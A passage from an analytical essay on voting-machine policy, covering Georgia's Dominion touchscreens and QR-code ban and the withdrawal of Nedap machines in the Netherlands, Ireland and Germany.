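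In September 2018 the federal judge in the case, Amy Totenberg, found that the voters were likely to win on part of their claim. But she let the state keep using the machines because the midterm elections were only weeks away and a sudden change might cause chaos. In August 2019 she barred the state from using them after 2019. She also told Georgia to prepare hand-marked ballots in case its new equipment was late.

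Legislators had already authorised a new system in the spring, and the state had chosen a supplier in July, so the judge's ruling mainly stopped the state from going back to the old machines. The lawsuit had still helped to make those machines indefensible.

The plaintiffs then challenged the new machines. Totenberg held a trial in January 2024 and dismissed the case in March 2025. She ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of personal harm that a federal court requires to decide a claim, so she did not decide whether the new system was secure enough.

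### A code that voters cannot read

Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech, the only computer scientist on the commission that advised Georgia on its new voting system, recommended hand-marked paper ballots. Most of the other members preferred ballot-marking devices, and the legislature agreed. Officials reasonably argued that voters were used to touchscreens and that a printed choice is never ambiguous, whereas people who mark paper by hand sometimes cross out one name and circle another.

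Georgia awarded the contract to Dominion Voting Systems, which had hired a former aide to Brian Kemp, secretary of state until 2018 and then governor. Dominion supplied about 30,000 machines for $107 million, under a contract that runs to 2029. Its competitor ES&S had looked well placed to win. Kemp's deputy chief of staff used to lobby for ES&S, and another senior aide had attended one of its events. Techdirt mistakenly reported that ES&S had won.

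A voter using the Dominion system picks candidates on a touchscreen. A printer then produces a sheet showing the choices both in English and in a QR code, a type of square barcode. The voter takes the sheet to a scanner, which reads the votes from the code rather than the English text, as Votebeat's *How the Georgia legislature left counties with no way to run* (2026) explains. The sheet then drops into a locked box.

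If the touchscreen prints the right names but the wrong code, or the scanner misreads a correct code, the voter can't tell, but anyone who later counts the names by hand will get a different total from the scanner's, which reveals the error. If the touchscreen prints the wrong name and a code to match, a hand count will agree with the scanner's wrong total. Only the voter can catch this error, by reading the sheet before scanning it.

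Alex Halderman, one of the three researchers who had written vote-moving software for a Diebold machine in 2006, was by then at the University of Michigan. He and Drew Springall of Auburn University examined Georgia's equipment for the *Curling* plaintiffs and found that malicious software could cause both kinds of fault, changing the code alone or the code and the names together. Someone with a few minutes at a touchscreen could install it, and someone with access to a county's central election computer could spread it to every touchscreen that computer prepared. At the trial, Halderman used a pen to restart a machine in a mode that gave him control of it.

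The court kept their report sealed from July 2021 until June 2023. In the meantime CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed nine flaws and recommended fixes. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election.

Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, a Republican, replied that Halderman had spent three months with the equipment in a laboratory, which no attacker at a polling place would have. He also cited a study in which MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, judged the attacks infeasible in practice. Dominion had paid for the study, and MITRE had assumed that officials strictly controlled access to the machines.

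In January 2021 the elections office in rural Coffee County let in a computer forensics firm working for Sidney Powell, a lawyer who was trying to overturn Trump's defeat. The firm copied the voting software, and Trump's supporters passed the copies around. The breach came to light more than a year later, and only because the *Curling* plaintiffs investigated. The code has appeared online (Amy 2026, *‘It just wasn’t going to happen’*). So people who claimed that someone had hacked the machines made a real attack easier, by giving any future attacker a copy of the software to practise on.

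Dominion wrote a software update to fix the flaws. Raffensperger's office postponed installing it until after the 2024 election because workers would have to update equipment in all 159 counties. The legislature then provided no money for the work. *Georgia's new secretary of state vows to 'take politics out'* (Bunch and Groves, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the state had not installed any security upgrade since buying the machines.

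### Whether voters read the printout

When Rivest defined software independence, he assumed that enough voters would check what a machine printed. Matthew Bernhard, Halderman and colleagues tested this assumption in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020). They had 241 people vote at mock polling places in Michigan libraries, on touchscreens that secretly changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40% of the participants looked over the printout and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

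Signs asking people to check made little difference. Reporting rose as high as 86% when participants voted from a written list of candidates and a poll worker reminded them, after printing, to compare the ballot with the list. Few people bring such a list to a real election. But real voters may be more careful, because participants in a mock election have no stake in who wins.

Georgia's own evidence is a little more encouraging, though it measures how long voters looked at their printouts, not how well they checked them. Audrey Haynes and M. V. Hood of the University of Georgia observed voters in November 2020 for the secretary of state's office and reported the results in *Georgia Voter Verification Study* (2021). About a fifth did not look at the printout, 31% glanced at it for less than a second, and 49% looked for at least a second, including 19% who looked for more than five. The ballot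 was long, and a one-second look might confirm the top line but not much below it.

To reverse a lead of 12,000 votes, malicious software would have to switch about 6,000 ballots. If 6.6% of the affected voters complained, officials across the state would hear from about 400 people, or two or three in each county. Poll workers would give them new ballots and most likely blame stray touches, as Tennessee's officials did in 2026, which would usually be the right explanation. Because the ballot is secret, a voter cannot prove what they touched. Even if officials became suspicious, they could not determine from the paper ballots who had won.

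### The 2020 hand count

Joe Biden beat Trump in Georgia by about 12,000 votes out of five million. Trump and his supporters falsely claimed that Dominion's machines had deleted or switched votes.

Raffensperger ordered a hand count of every ballot in the presidential race. Workers read the printed names, not the codes, so the count directly tested the scanners. It confirmed Biden's win, and the statewide totals differed from the machine count by about 0.1 percent. It also turned up nearly 6,000 ballots in four counties that officials had forgotten to scan or upload. Including them reduced Biden's lead slightly. Trump then requested a second machine count, which also showed that Biden had won.

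Georgia's old machines kept no paper record of votes, so officials could not have done a hand count. But a hand count can't by itself rule out that the new touchscreens printed wrong names without voters noticing. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened, and state and federal investigations found no fraud that changed the result. Dominion sued several of the people and broadcasters who had accused it, and Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle.

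The count also took a lot of labor, even though it covered only one of the dozens of contests on a full ballot. Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, needed roughly 275 two-person teams for four to five days, its elections director later said.

### A ban without a replacement

In 2024 the Republican legislature banned the use of QR codes for the official count from July 1, 2026. The ban pleased Trump's supporters and some of the advocates who had criticised the codes for years. Counting the printed names instead would let voters read what was counted, but it would not solve the larger problem, which was that a touchscreen could print a wrong name without anyone noticing.

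Legislators did not say what should replace the codes or who would pay. Raffensperger's office estimated that modifying the system so that software read the printed text would cost $25 million to $26 million, and that replacing it would cost up to $300 million. The legislature appropriated nothing. Gabriel Sterling, the office's chief operating officer, called the ban "a solution in search of a problem" and spent two years warning that the deadline was impossible to meet.

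County election officials, who would have to run any replacement system, were alarmed too. In March 2026 a House committee backed a bill to delay the ban until 2028. Deidre Holden, who runs elections in Paulding County, welcomed it because the timetable had been her biggest worry. The House passed the bill, but the Senate declined to take it up, and legislators adjourned in April with the ban still due to take effect. Some people suggested using the emergency procedure of paper ballots, but Joseph Kirk, the head of the association of county election officials, replied that "we shouldn't plan to have an emergency in November."

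The State Election Board, which makes election rules and hears complaints, could not settle the matter either. A majority of its members were aligned with Trump, and in March the board voted 4–0 to urge a move to hand-marked ballots "as soon as practicable". But on May 1 it voted 4–1 against forcing counties to use them. Its chair, John Fervier, said the board did not have the authority (AJC, *State Election Board rejects paper ballots amid looming voting mess*, 2026). Georgia's Supreme Court had already struck down several of the board's rules on similar grounds.

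By June the counties had two conflicting sets of instructions. Raffensperger's office told those holding a July special election to have scanners count the codes on election night. Software would then read the names from images of the ballots to produce the official result. Two days later the board objected that no law authorised this and told counties to use hand-marked ballots if the deadline stood. A lawyer for the state attorney general warned that officials would obviously be confused, as the Associated Press reported in *Georgia's vote-counting method will soon be banned* (2026).

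Governor Kemp called a special session. Senate Republicans added a full hand recount of the top two races to the delay, and Democrats objected that hand counts are slower and less accurate. The compromise that passed on June 23 required a hand recount only for certain state offices at the top of the ballot, and only when the margin was within half a percentage point (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). The clause was badly drafted and, read literally, outlawed any wider margin of victory.

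Kemp signed the law two days later. It postponed the ban to January 1, 2028, and, as Capitol Beat reported, removed the secretary of state from planning the next system. That work went to a committee of six legislators, five of them Republicans, and three people chosen by Kemp. Republican legislators blamed Raffensperger for sticking with QR codes, and he blamed them for failing to choose and pay for a replacement.

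A late amendment required the committee to plan for hand-marked ballots that would be printed as each voter arrived. But legislators kept an older clause that defines the official vote as the text "marked and printed by" an electronic machine. Marilyn Marks, who leads the Coalition for Good Governance, argued that this made another touchscreen system inevitable. Victor Anderson, the Republican who chaired the House elections committee, said the clause was only about counting (Groves 2026, *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028*).

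### Who kept the touchscreens

Suppliers had money at stake. Georgia is the only one of the ten largest states that uses a single voting system, so one sale covers all 159 counties. During the 2026 session ES&S had nine lobbyists in Georgia, nearly double the year before, including a former Democratic secretary of state and a former chair of the state Republican Party. Dominion's successor had six, including a former deputy chief of staff to Kemp. *Georgia voting overhaul could bring big payday to companies* (Groves and Hallerman, 2026) describes ES&S as seeking a new statewide contract. The company with the most lobbyists therefore stood to gain if Georgia got rid of its machines early. Olson's theory explains the lobbying well enough, but in this case the suppliers' concentrated interests conflicted.

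The people who pressed for delay mostly had other motives. County officials did not want to retrain thousands of poll workers a few months before a major election. The ACLU of Georgia (2026), a civil liberties group, counted the delay among its victories because it left time to plan, pay for and test a new system. Even Verified Voting, a nonprofit that recommends hand-marked ballots for most voters, thought a change in 2026 was unworkable. WABE's *A last-minute change to Georgia’s ballot QR code bill could steer voting* (2026) quotes Verified Voting's policy director, Mark Lindeman, as saying there "just wasn't enough time to put it together".

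This coalition protected the machines only in a weak sense, since many of its members would have been happy to see them removed later. The best explanation for the failure in 2026 is that nobody had prepared a substitute. In 2019, by contrast, Georgia removed a statewide system within months of a court order. The legislature had by then approved the money, the state had picked a supplier, and the judge had insisted on a fallback. In 2026 the ban was law, but there was no money for a replacement and nobody had chosen one. The legislature could have done both. The secretary of state had to certify any new system but could not fund one, and the election board could do little more than pass resolutions.

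Raffensperger shares some of the blame. He had certified the Dominion system and defended it throughout, and his office had two years' notice of the ban. An official less committed to the machines might have pushed harder for an alternative. The false claims about 2020 may also have made him slower to act on the real flaws, because Trump's supporters would have taken any urgent repair as an admission that the claims were true.

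The people who gained from the machines had more influence earlier. In 2006 the state's elections director helped defeat a proposal for a paper record, and paperless voting lasted another 13 years. The state's decision in 2019 to buy one touchscreen system for every county also made it harder to replace the machines again. Georgia has to switch all its counties at once, whereas in states where counties choose their own equipment, a few can try hand-marked ballots and the others can copy them if it goes well.

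Whether the current system is entrenched depends partly on whether Georgia would buy it again today. The legislature's instructions to its committee suggest it would not, and about 70% of American voters live where most people mark ballots by hand. But Holden says most of the voters she talks to are comfortable with the touchscreens, and many officials still prefer them.

### Liberty Vote and the 2028 deadline

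In October 2025 Scott Leiendecker, a former Republican election official from St. Louis, bought Dominion and renamed it Liberty Vote. He had founded KnowInk, which makes the tablets that poll workers use to check voters in. Leiendecker promoted hand-marked ballots, but Georgia kept using the same machines and software under the same contract. The sale did not satisfy Trump either, and in January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that he regretted not having sent the National Guard to seize voting machines after the 2020 election.

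Arguments about the old equipment continued into the autumn. The software has another flaw, which cannot change votes but could let someone match voters to their ballots by working out when each ballot was cast. Republican Party organisations asked the State Election Board to make counties shuffle the ballots before scanning them, but two Republicans on the board criticised the idea, as Thanawala (2026) reported in *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan*. Less than two weeks before early voting began, the board also voted, in a split decision, for a software update. Some members wanted to invite federal agencies in if Raffensperger refused, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026). The update did not happen.

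Seven suppliers had pitched new systems to the legislature's committee by mid-October. According to WSB-TV's *Georgia committee evaluates future voting machines to replace Dominion* (2026), Liberty Vote argued that it could meet the 2028 deadline better than its rivals because it was already in Georgia. This may well be true, and it is a clear example of Pierson's increasing returns. The less time the state leaves itself, the greater an incumbent supplier's advantage, even if its product is no better.

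The November election changed who will decide on a new voting system. Penny Brown Reynolds, a Democrat and former judge, won the race for secretary of state by about 11 points. During the campaign she favoured voting machines because she considered hand-marked ballots less accurate (Groves, 2026, *Georgia midterms will decide who OKs how people vote*), though she has also said she is open to either. Her transition team includes Cathy Cox, who brought in the paperless machines in 2002. From January Democrats will also hold the governorship and the state House, while Republicans keep a slim Senate majority (Cohen, 2026, *‘Not a side quest’*), so any new system will need votes from both parties.

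The committee must make its recommendations by January 31, 2027. Legislators must then pass a bill and fund the new system before their session ends in the spring. Buying the system would take another four to six months, and a losing bidder could delay the purchase in court (Groves, 2026, *Georgia is shopping for a new voting system for 2028*). After that, the secretary of state must certify the system, and the counties must test it and train their workers before a presidential primary that usually falls in March. When Georgia last introduced a new system, in 2020, voters in the June primary waited in long lines while poll workers, many trained online because of the pandemic, struggled with the machines. If the legislature misses its deadline again, it can postpone the ban again, and Liberty Vote's contract runs until 2029.

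## One Dutch voting machine withdrawn in three countries

Georgia banned the way its voting machines count votes before anyone had prepared a substitute. The Netherlands, Ireland and Germany were better placed, because they could go back to pencil and paper. All three had bought voting machines from the Dutch company Nedap and later gave them up. The pressure came from a group of hackers in the Netherlands, an expert commission in Ireland and two voters in Germany.

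The usual Nedap machine was paperless and had a large panel with a button for each candidate. Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, describe it as a simple computer with a 1980s processor and a program stored on removable chips. After the polls closed, officials could compare the votes for each candidate with the party totals and the overall total. But the same software had produced all three, so they could agree and still be wrong.

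| Country | Use of Nedap machines | Who stopped them | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About 90% of municipalities by 2006 | Ministers, under pressure from campaigners | Ballot secrecy at first, then the lack of a recount |
| Ireland | Trials in 2002, then 7,500 machines for the whole country | The government, after a commission's report | Nobody had shown that the system was accurate and secret |
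| Germany | About two million voters in 2005 | The Constitutional Court | Ordinary citizens could not check the count |

### How the Dutch ministry lost control

In 1966 thirteen Dutch municipalities tried American machines designed for short lists of candidates, and an abnormal number of votes were blank. The interior ministry then turned to TNO, a state-founded research institute, for a Dutch design, which Nedap built. Neither the ministry nor the Electoral Council, which advises on elections and declares national results, set requirements for the machine's internal workings.

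Forty years later the government asked two outsiders, Loek Hermans and Mark van Twist, to find out how it had come to approve the machines. In *Stemmachines, een verweesd dossier* ("Voting machines, an orphaned file", 2007), they found that the ministry had worked on its first detailed rules from 1990 to 1997. TNO wrote the technical part. Officials thought a consulting firm was steering the work, while the consultants thought they were only chairing the meetings.

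The resulting specifications covered the size of the buttons and the force needed to press them. Stored votes had to survive a power cut, and the failure rate could be no higher than one in a million. The specifications included very little about deliberate fraud and nothing about a recount. Jacob Kohnstamm, the junior minister responsible, said nobody would need to check the machine's printed totals afterwards because one could assume they matched the votes cast on it, which is the assumption a recount is supposed to test.

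The rules allowed several institutes to test machines, partly so that TNO would face competition, but Kohnstamm appointed only TNO. TNO had helped design the first Dutch machine and then helped write the rules, and now it alone judged whether machines met them. To get approval, a supplier sent the ministry a letter with a statement from TNO that the supplier's machines sufficiently resembled a tested prototype. The ministry did not officially receive the test reports and did not know what TNO's test plan contained. The public could not see the reports or the source code.

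Some of this looks like capture. In 1992 Nedap asked officials to exempt from testing the device that loaded candidates' names into its machines, and they agreed. The ministry later asked TNO not to cast doubt on the rules in its dealings with suppliers. But Hermans and van Twist mostly describe neglect. The officials in charge were lawyers with little technical knowledge, and their ministers cared more about plans for a new electoral system and internet voting. The suppliers had followed the rules, which were weak.

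The neglect continued despite several warnings. In 1998, a year after issuing the rules, Kohnstamm asked the Electoral Council about a paper trail. The council turned this into a general review of election computing. The consultants' report that followed did not discuss paper, but it found errors in the software that added up the results. The next minister promised parliament a legal procedure for approving that software, but by 2007 it still did not exist. In 2005 another minister, Alexander Pechtold, told parliament that a physical recount was unnecessary because the machines had never lost a vote, although he had no independent record to check this against.

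### The supplier who threatened to stop

A small company, Groenendaal Bureau voor Verkiezingsuitslagen, supplied the software that added up the results. More than 90% of municipalities used the program, which also held the lists of parties and candidates. The 1997 rules covered only the voting machines, so nobody had to test or approve the program. Kohnstamm wrote in 1998 that an election without Nedap and Groenendaal was no longer really conceivable. Hermans and van Twist report that he had always found the company's position terrifying.

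The company sometimes expected political parties to adapt to its equipment. In September 1997 it wrote to four large parties to ask whether they would list no more than thirty candidates, because longer lists did not fit well on the panel. Not all of them did. According to Jacobs and Pieters, the machines gave an advantage in 1998 to candidates in 31st place, whose names appeared at the top of a second column, next to the party leaders.

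The Electoral Council both advised ministers and was a customer of Groenendaal, and it never reconciled the two roles. It repeatedly warned ministers about the company's near-monopoly but did not look for another supplier until very late. The council had reason to be grateful to the company, since government statisticians used to spend the weekend after each election working out the result. One of Groenendaal's partners was even listed in the ministry's staff directory as an adviser to the council. Hermans and van Twist called the relationship an "embrace". It looks more like capture than anything the ministry did, although the council's public warnings count against that reading.

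In the autumn of 2006 the company's founder, Jan Groenendaal, tried to use this dependence. *Dutch eVoting Scandal* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a press report on letters released under freedom-of-information law, which said that before the parliamentary election that November he had threatened to stop "cooperating" unless the government met his requests. Hermans and van Twist describe emails pressing the state to take over his company. On election day, November 22, he pressed for the same thing in a letter to Atzo Nicolaï, the minister then responsible for elections.

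Nicolaï wanted nothing to do with the idea, but his officials kept emailing Groenendaal about a meeting until January. It is hard to judge how much damage Groenendaal could have done. The ministry had no contract with him, and Hermans and van Twist thought the machine suppliers could have found another programmer while the council added up the results by hand. The council agreed in 2007 that this was possible. A few years earlier, though, it had stressed how much the calculation depended on computers, and it would have been risky to find out only a few weeks before an election whether it could manage without them.

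### Why officials and voters had trusted the machines

In 2021 the researcher David Duenas-Cid interviewed people directly involved in the dispute, including campaigners, election officials, ministry staff and journalists. He could not reach the suppliers. The interviews were few and took place some fifteen years after the events, so they are better evidence of how people now explain their trust than of exactly what they thought at the time.

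Convenience came up repeatedly as a reason for using the machines. A Dutch ballot can list more than 600 candidates, and the voter picks one, so a person counting by hand must unfold a huge sheet to find a single mark. The machines spared the municipalities, which run the elections, this work. They also let municipalities keep polling stations open later and still announce results early. Nedap's machines were robust and lasted ten years or more, which made them fairly cheap.

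Years of elections without apparent problems then led people to stop asking questions. One interviewee in *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (Duenas-Cid, 2024) said that people are critical of a system at first, but after ten years "everybody kind of nods off". Another said that officials had trusted the suppliers to program the machines and the municipalities to guard them, and so never thought about what might go wrong. Nobody had found fraud, but competent fraud on these machines would have left no evidence.

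Dutch elections were also less tense than American ones, because seats are shared out in proportion to the national vote and a party needs only about 0.67% of it to win one. Most serious parties therefore get into parliament, and few people feel cheated. The ministry used this to defend the machines, arguing that small numbers of votes would not have a major influence on the result. That is a fair point about a fault in one machine, but software copied to thousands of machines could shift far more votes.

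### From a polling station in Amsterdam to national television

Amsterdam was one of the last cities to stop using paper ballots. In 2004 its council refused to spend €400,000 on 480 Nedap machines, partly because their software was secret (Figueiredo, 2004, *Amsterdam rejects voting machines*). Two years later the city instead used touchscreens from Sdu, the former state printing company, which also treated its source code as a trade secret.

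Rop Gonggrijp, a well-known hacker, first encountered a voting computer when he went to vote in Amsterdam's municipal election in March 2006. That summer he started a group called Wij vertrouwen stemcomputers niet ("We don't trust voting computers"), and Maurice Wessling soon joined him. The word "computers" was part of the group's argument, because "machine" suggests a device with one fixed purpose, while a computer does whatever it is programmed to do.

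The campaigners began with freedom-of-information requests. According to NDI's *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*, the documents they obtained revealed security flaws and showed how far the government had handed elections over to suppliers. Silicon Republic's *E-voting machines successfully hacked* reports that the group also used technical documents from the Irish environment department, which had bought the same type of machine.

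The campaigners also needed machines to examine. No rule stopped a municipality from lending or selling its Nedaps, so they borrowed some and bought others. They took the machines apart and reverse-engineered the software, working out how it operated from the finished program. They could then write their own version, which counted votes normally until they chose to rig the count. They also made the machine play chess to show that it was a computer.

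On October 4, 2006, seven weeks before the election, the group demonstrated the attack on national television. EDRi's *European e-voting machines cracked by Dutch group* describes how they replaced two chips in less than five minutes. One of Duenas-Cid's interviewees called the broadcast "absolutely decisive". Two days later the group published a technical report, which also explained how radio signals from the machine could reveal how people were voting.

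Nicolaï promised to seal the machines and replace their chips with ones that nobody could reprogram. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, he added that officials would check several hundred Nedaps after the vote, before the Electoral Council declared the result. These steps made tampering harder, but even a chip that nobody can reprogram can be swapped, and inspecting a machine after an election cannot prove that its totals were right. Shortly before the election, government forensic experts found that in some cases a person could exchange a machine's vote memory unnoticed, despite the new seals. Nicolaï told parliament this in confidence, and the election went ahead.

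### Why secrecy moved the minister

The chips were arguably the bigger danger. Someone who changed the software could steal votes without anyone knowing, while someone with a radio receiver could spy on voters at one polling station. But Nicolaï withdrew machines because of the radio signals. The Elections Act allowed the government to approve a machine only if it guaranteed a secret ballot, and the constitution also protected secrecy. Neither required that anyone be able to check the count, so a machine could be legal even if its totals were unverifiable.

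The campaigners understood this and spent October talking about secrecy. A computer's display gives off faint radio waves, and the right equipment can extract information from them about what is on the screen. The Nedap's display was most revealing when a voter chose the Christen-Democratisch Appèl, the prime minister's party. The accent in the party's name changed the display's refresh rate, which a receiver could easily detect.

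Nicolaï asked the Dutch intelligence service to take measurements. Nedap solved its problem with a simple change, removing accents from the display. After that the signal was hard to pick up from more than about five metres away, which Nicolaï considered an acceptable risk. Sdu's touchscreens were much worse, because someone tens of metres away might be able to reconstruct the whole screen.

On October 30, about three weeks before the election, Nicolaï suspended approval of the Sdu machines. This affected about a tenth of voters, including everyone in Amsterdam, which went back to paper. Other cities, such as Eindhoven and Tilburg, received extra Nedaps. The campaign's legal argument got the Sdu machines removed, but it immediately moved some voters to the type that the campaigners had reprogrammed on television.

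Sdu spent the winter trying to get its approval back. One version reduced the signal by showing red letters on a green background, which many people found hard to read. The company could not find out exactly what standard it had to meet, because the intelligence service used secret NATO norms. Sdu won a court case that forced the government to retest its machines, but they failed again. Amsterdam had already lost patience and chosen paper for the provincial elections of March 2007.

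### Two commissions and a 100-kilogram printer

Nicolaï had also promised an independent review, which became two commissions. Hermans and van Twist reviewed past events for one of them and reported in April 2007. They recommended that the minister set security requirements himself and that voters be able to check how a machine had recorded their vote. They also wanted meaningful recounts, which the existing machines could not provide. International observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had made much the same recommendations in March.

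A former minister, Frits Korthals Altes, led the second commission, which looked at the future. Its members included Bart Jacobs, one of the two computer scientists whose history of Dutch electronic voting appears above. In *Voting with confidence* (2007), published on September 27, the Election Process Advisory Commission preferred paper because anyone could understand and check it. But the huge ballots were hard to count, so the commission proposed a compromise. A computer would print the voter's choice on a small slip, the voter would read it and put it in a ballot box, and a separate machine would count the slips.

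The commission rejected the American idea of adding a paper trail to a machine that also kept votes in its memory. The two records might not match, and officials would still be relying on software to store votes correctly. In the proposed system, the paper would be the only record of the vote. Scanning ordinary ballots, as in much of the United States, seemed impractical because the sheets were too big for standard equipment. Cutting them into separate pages might let people use the spare pages for fraud.

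The government announced that same week that it would give up the existing machines, mainly because they had no paper trail. On October 1 a court, probably the District Court of Alkmaar, also ruled against the machines in a case the campaigners had brought in March. Accounts disagree about which court it was, but EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* names Alkmaar and correctly ties the decision to the campaigners' administrative case. The judge found that the government had not properly authorised about 9,000 Nedap machines used in the previous two elections, and that at least one type had no certification, according to The Register's *Dutch pull the plug on e-voting* (2007). The election results remained valid. Later that month the government withdrew the 1997 rules.

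The proposed printers might still have allowed electronic voting to return. Engineers built a prototype with a thick metal shield to block radio signals, but it weighed almost 100 kilograms. Officials would also have had to test thousands of printers individually. On May 16, 2008, the government decided to use paper for the near future. It hoped to let poll workers count the paper votes by typing them into a machine like the Nedap, but parliament refused.

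The public had not demanded any of this. Duenas-Cid cites election surveys in which the share of voters with high trust in the machines fell from 84% in 2006 to 69% in 2010. Even in 2010, 47% preferred machines and 24% preferred paper. Many municipalities were angry about the extra work and thought the danger was theoretical. The campaign succeeded by convincing ministers, members of parliament and a judge.

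The Netherlands continued to use software to add up election results after it withdrew the voting machines. In February 2017 the government said that votes in the coming parliamentary election would be counted only by hand because of fears about hacking (NL Times, *Hacking concerns result in Dutch election votes to be counted by hand*, 2017). In 2023 the Dutch interior ministry told parliament that the Electoral Council had ended its contract with the company developing new election software (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023). The council did not ask Groenendaal for a licence to its software until March 2007, when it wanted to depend less on that company.

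### Ireland's machines in storage

Ireland bought its voting machines before it had properly examined them. Three constituencies tried Nedap machines in the general election of May 2002. The government was pleased and ordered about 7,500, enough for the whole country, to use in the European and local elections of June 2004. Groenendaal supplied the counting software. Counting is harder in Ireland than in the Netherlands because Irish voters rank the candidates and officials transfer votes between them over several rounds.

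Opposition parties and Irish Citizens for Trustworthy Evoting objected that the system had no paper trail. Zerflow, a security firm, had already warned that someone could swap the lists of candidates or reach the vote memory from the back of the machine, though it softened some of its findings in a second report. In March 2004 the government gave in and set up an independent Commission on Electronic Voting, led by a judge, Matthew Smith.

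The commission had only a few weeks before its report was due. The suppliers were still changing the software, and the commission had not been able to examine all of the source code. At the end of April it said that it could not recommend the system for the June elections, because nobody had yet proved to its satisfaction that the machines would work accurately and keep votes secret. It stressed that it had not found that the machines would fail.

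This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to use the machines. Dutch ministers, by contrast, had treated the absence of known failures as evidence of reliability. The Irish government abandoned its plans for June, and the country voted on paper. In a fuller report in 2006, the commission was prepared to recommend the voting machines if the suppliers made certain changes, but it could not recommend the software that managed the election and counted the votes.

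News of Ireland's decision barely reached Dutch politicians. In April 2004 two members of parliament asked whether Ireland's doubts about the machines also applied in the Netherlands. The minister, Thom de Graaf, replied at length that the machines had always received a great deal of attention. Days later Ireland dropped them. Dutch officials drafted a letter to tell parliament, but it never reached the minister. The ministry did not order its own study, although almost the whole country was voting on Nedap machines.

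The Irish government was slow to admit that its purchase had failed. The prime minister, Bertie Ahern, kept defending the machines and complained about the country's "stupid aul pencils". The machines sat in storage, many of them at an army camp, and the government did not formally abandon the project until 2009. By 2010 it had cost €54.6 million, including about €3 million for storage. In 2012 a recycling company bought the machines for €70,267, or about €9 each.

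The commission kept Ireland from holding an election on untested machines, but only after the money had been spent. If the contract had made payment depend on independent approval, the suppliers would have had to bear more of the loss. The commission also had no power to dispose of the machines. Because the unused machines posed no danger to an election, ministers could put off the embarrassment of scrapping them for another eight years.

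### The German Constitutional Court

About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the federal election of September 2005. Two voters, the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, a physicist, challenged the election. Parliament rejected their complaint, so they went to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, gave the court expert evidence but did not bring the case, although Jacobs and Pieters credit it to the club. The club was also in contact with the Dutch campaigners.

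The Wiesners argued that the public had no way to check the machines' count, and on March 3, 2009, the court agreed. They did not have to prove that anyone had tampered with the machines. The court reasoned from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. Because citizens hand power to their representatives through elections, they must be able to see for themselves that an election was honest. The court concluded that all essential steps of an election must be open to public scrutiny, unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception.

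The court held that when machines are used, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special technical knowledge. With paper ballots, anyone can watch people empty the box and count the votes at the polling station. Large-scale cheating with paper takes many people and carries a high risk of discovery. A single error or piece of malicious code in a voting machine can affect far more votes and may leave no visible sign. An on-screen vote confirmation or a printout of the totals only shows what the software has recorded.

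Germany had official tests too. Its national metrology institute examined sample machines before the interior ministry approved them. The court accepted that these tests had some value but ruled that they could not replace checks by citizens. The machines prevented people from spoiling their ballots by accident, but the court held that this did not justify giving up all ability to check the result. Speed did not justify this either, because the constitution does not require a result within hours and Germany had already produced preliminary results on election night with paper ballots.

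The court left in place the law that allowed voting machines but struck down the regulation under which the ministry had approved them, because the regulation did not require a result that people could check. It suggested that a machine might be acceptable if it also produced a paper record that voters could see before casting their vote and that officials kept for a later check, or if it scanned ballots that voters had marked on paper. The court let the 2005 election stand because there was no sign that the machines had gone wrong, and it gave parliament's continuity more weight than a merely possible error.

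The German standard is stricter than software independence, the engineers' requirement that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. A voting system whose count any competent cryptographer could prove correct might still fail the German standard, because most people would have to take the cryptographer's word for it. The standard may therefore rule out some very good systems. But the Dutch had relied on a small circle of specialists at TNO, and nobody outside that circle could tell that the specialists were not testing for fraud.

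### Paper in reserve and little power at stake

All three countries still knew how to run an election on paper, which clearly made it easier to withdraw the machines. Ireland had never stopped doing so, and most Germans had never voted on a machine. In the Netherlands, polling booths, ballots and pencils were available wherever they were needed in November 2006, although officials had only about three weeks' notice. Amsterdam had voted on paper until that year, so its late conversion preserved the kind of working alternative that Collingridge recommended.

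Paper did not appeal to the people who had to count it. Dutch municipalities had bought machines to get away from paper ballots, and the government returned to full hand counting only after the shielded printer had failed. Returning to hand counting would be considerably harder for a county in Georgia, which would have to count dozens of contests, whereas a Dutch voter makes only one choice on each ballot. The county could still use scanners to count hand-marked ballots.

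Paper voting also has weaknesses. Dutch voters can sign their vote over to somebody else, and each person may cast two such proxy votes. In April 2026 the town of Gorinchem had to repeat its council election because people were suspected of soliciting proxies and forging signatures. Councillors voted 13 to 12 for the rerun, according to DutchNews' *Gorinchem holds new election after claims of proxy vote fraud* (2026). Some polling stations had noticed an unusually high number of proxies, which gave the police and the council something to investigate.

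The second objection is harder to answer. No party in the Netherlands or Germany owed its power to the machines, so politicians could give them up without endangering their positions. All eight parties at the parliamentary debate on October 31, 2006, supported Nicolaï's decision to suspend the Sdu touchscreens. Ireland's government had more to lose, because it had spent heavily and staked its reputation on the project over the opposition's protests, but it was risking embarrassment rather than its hold on office. A government that believed the machines kept it in power would probably not have appointed an independent commission a few months before an election, or followed its advice.

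Money already spent, a supplier's income and the convenience of local officials all favoured keeping these machines. Those factors were enough to keep Dutch ministers from acting on warnings for eight years, and they persisted after 2008. Municipalities were still asking for their machines back when Duenas-Cid did his interviews in 2021.

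## India and Brazil, where election authorities defend their own machines

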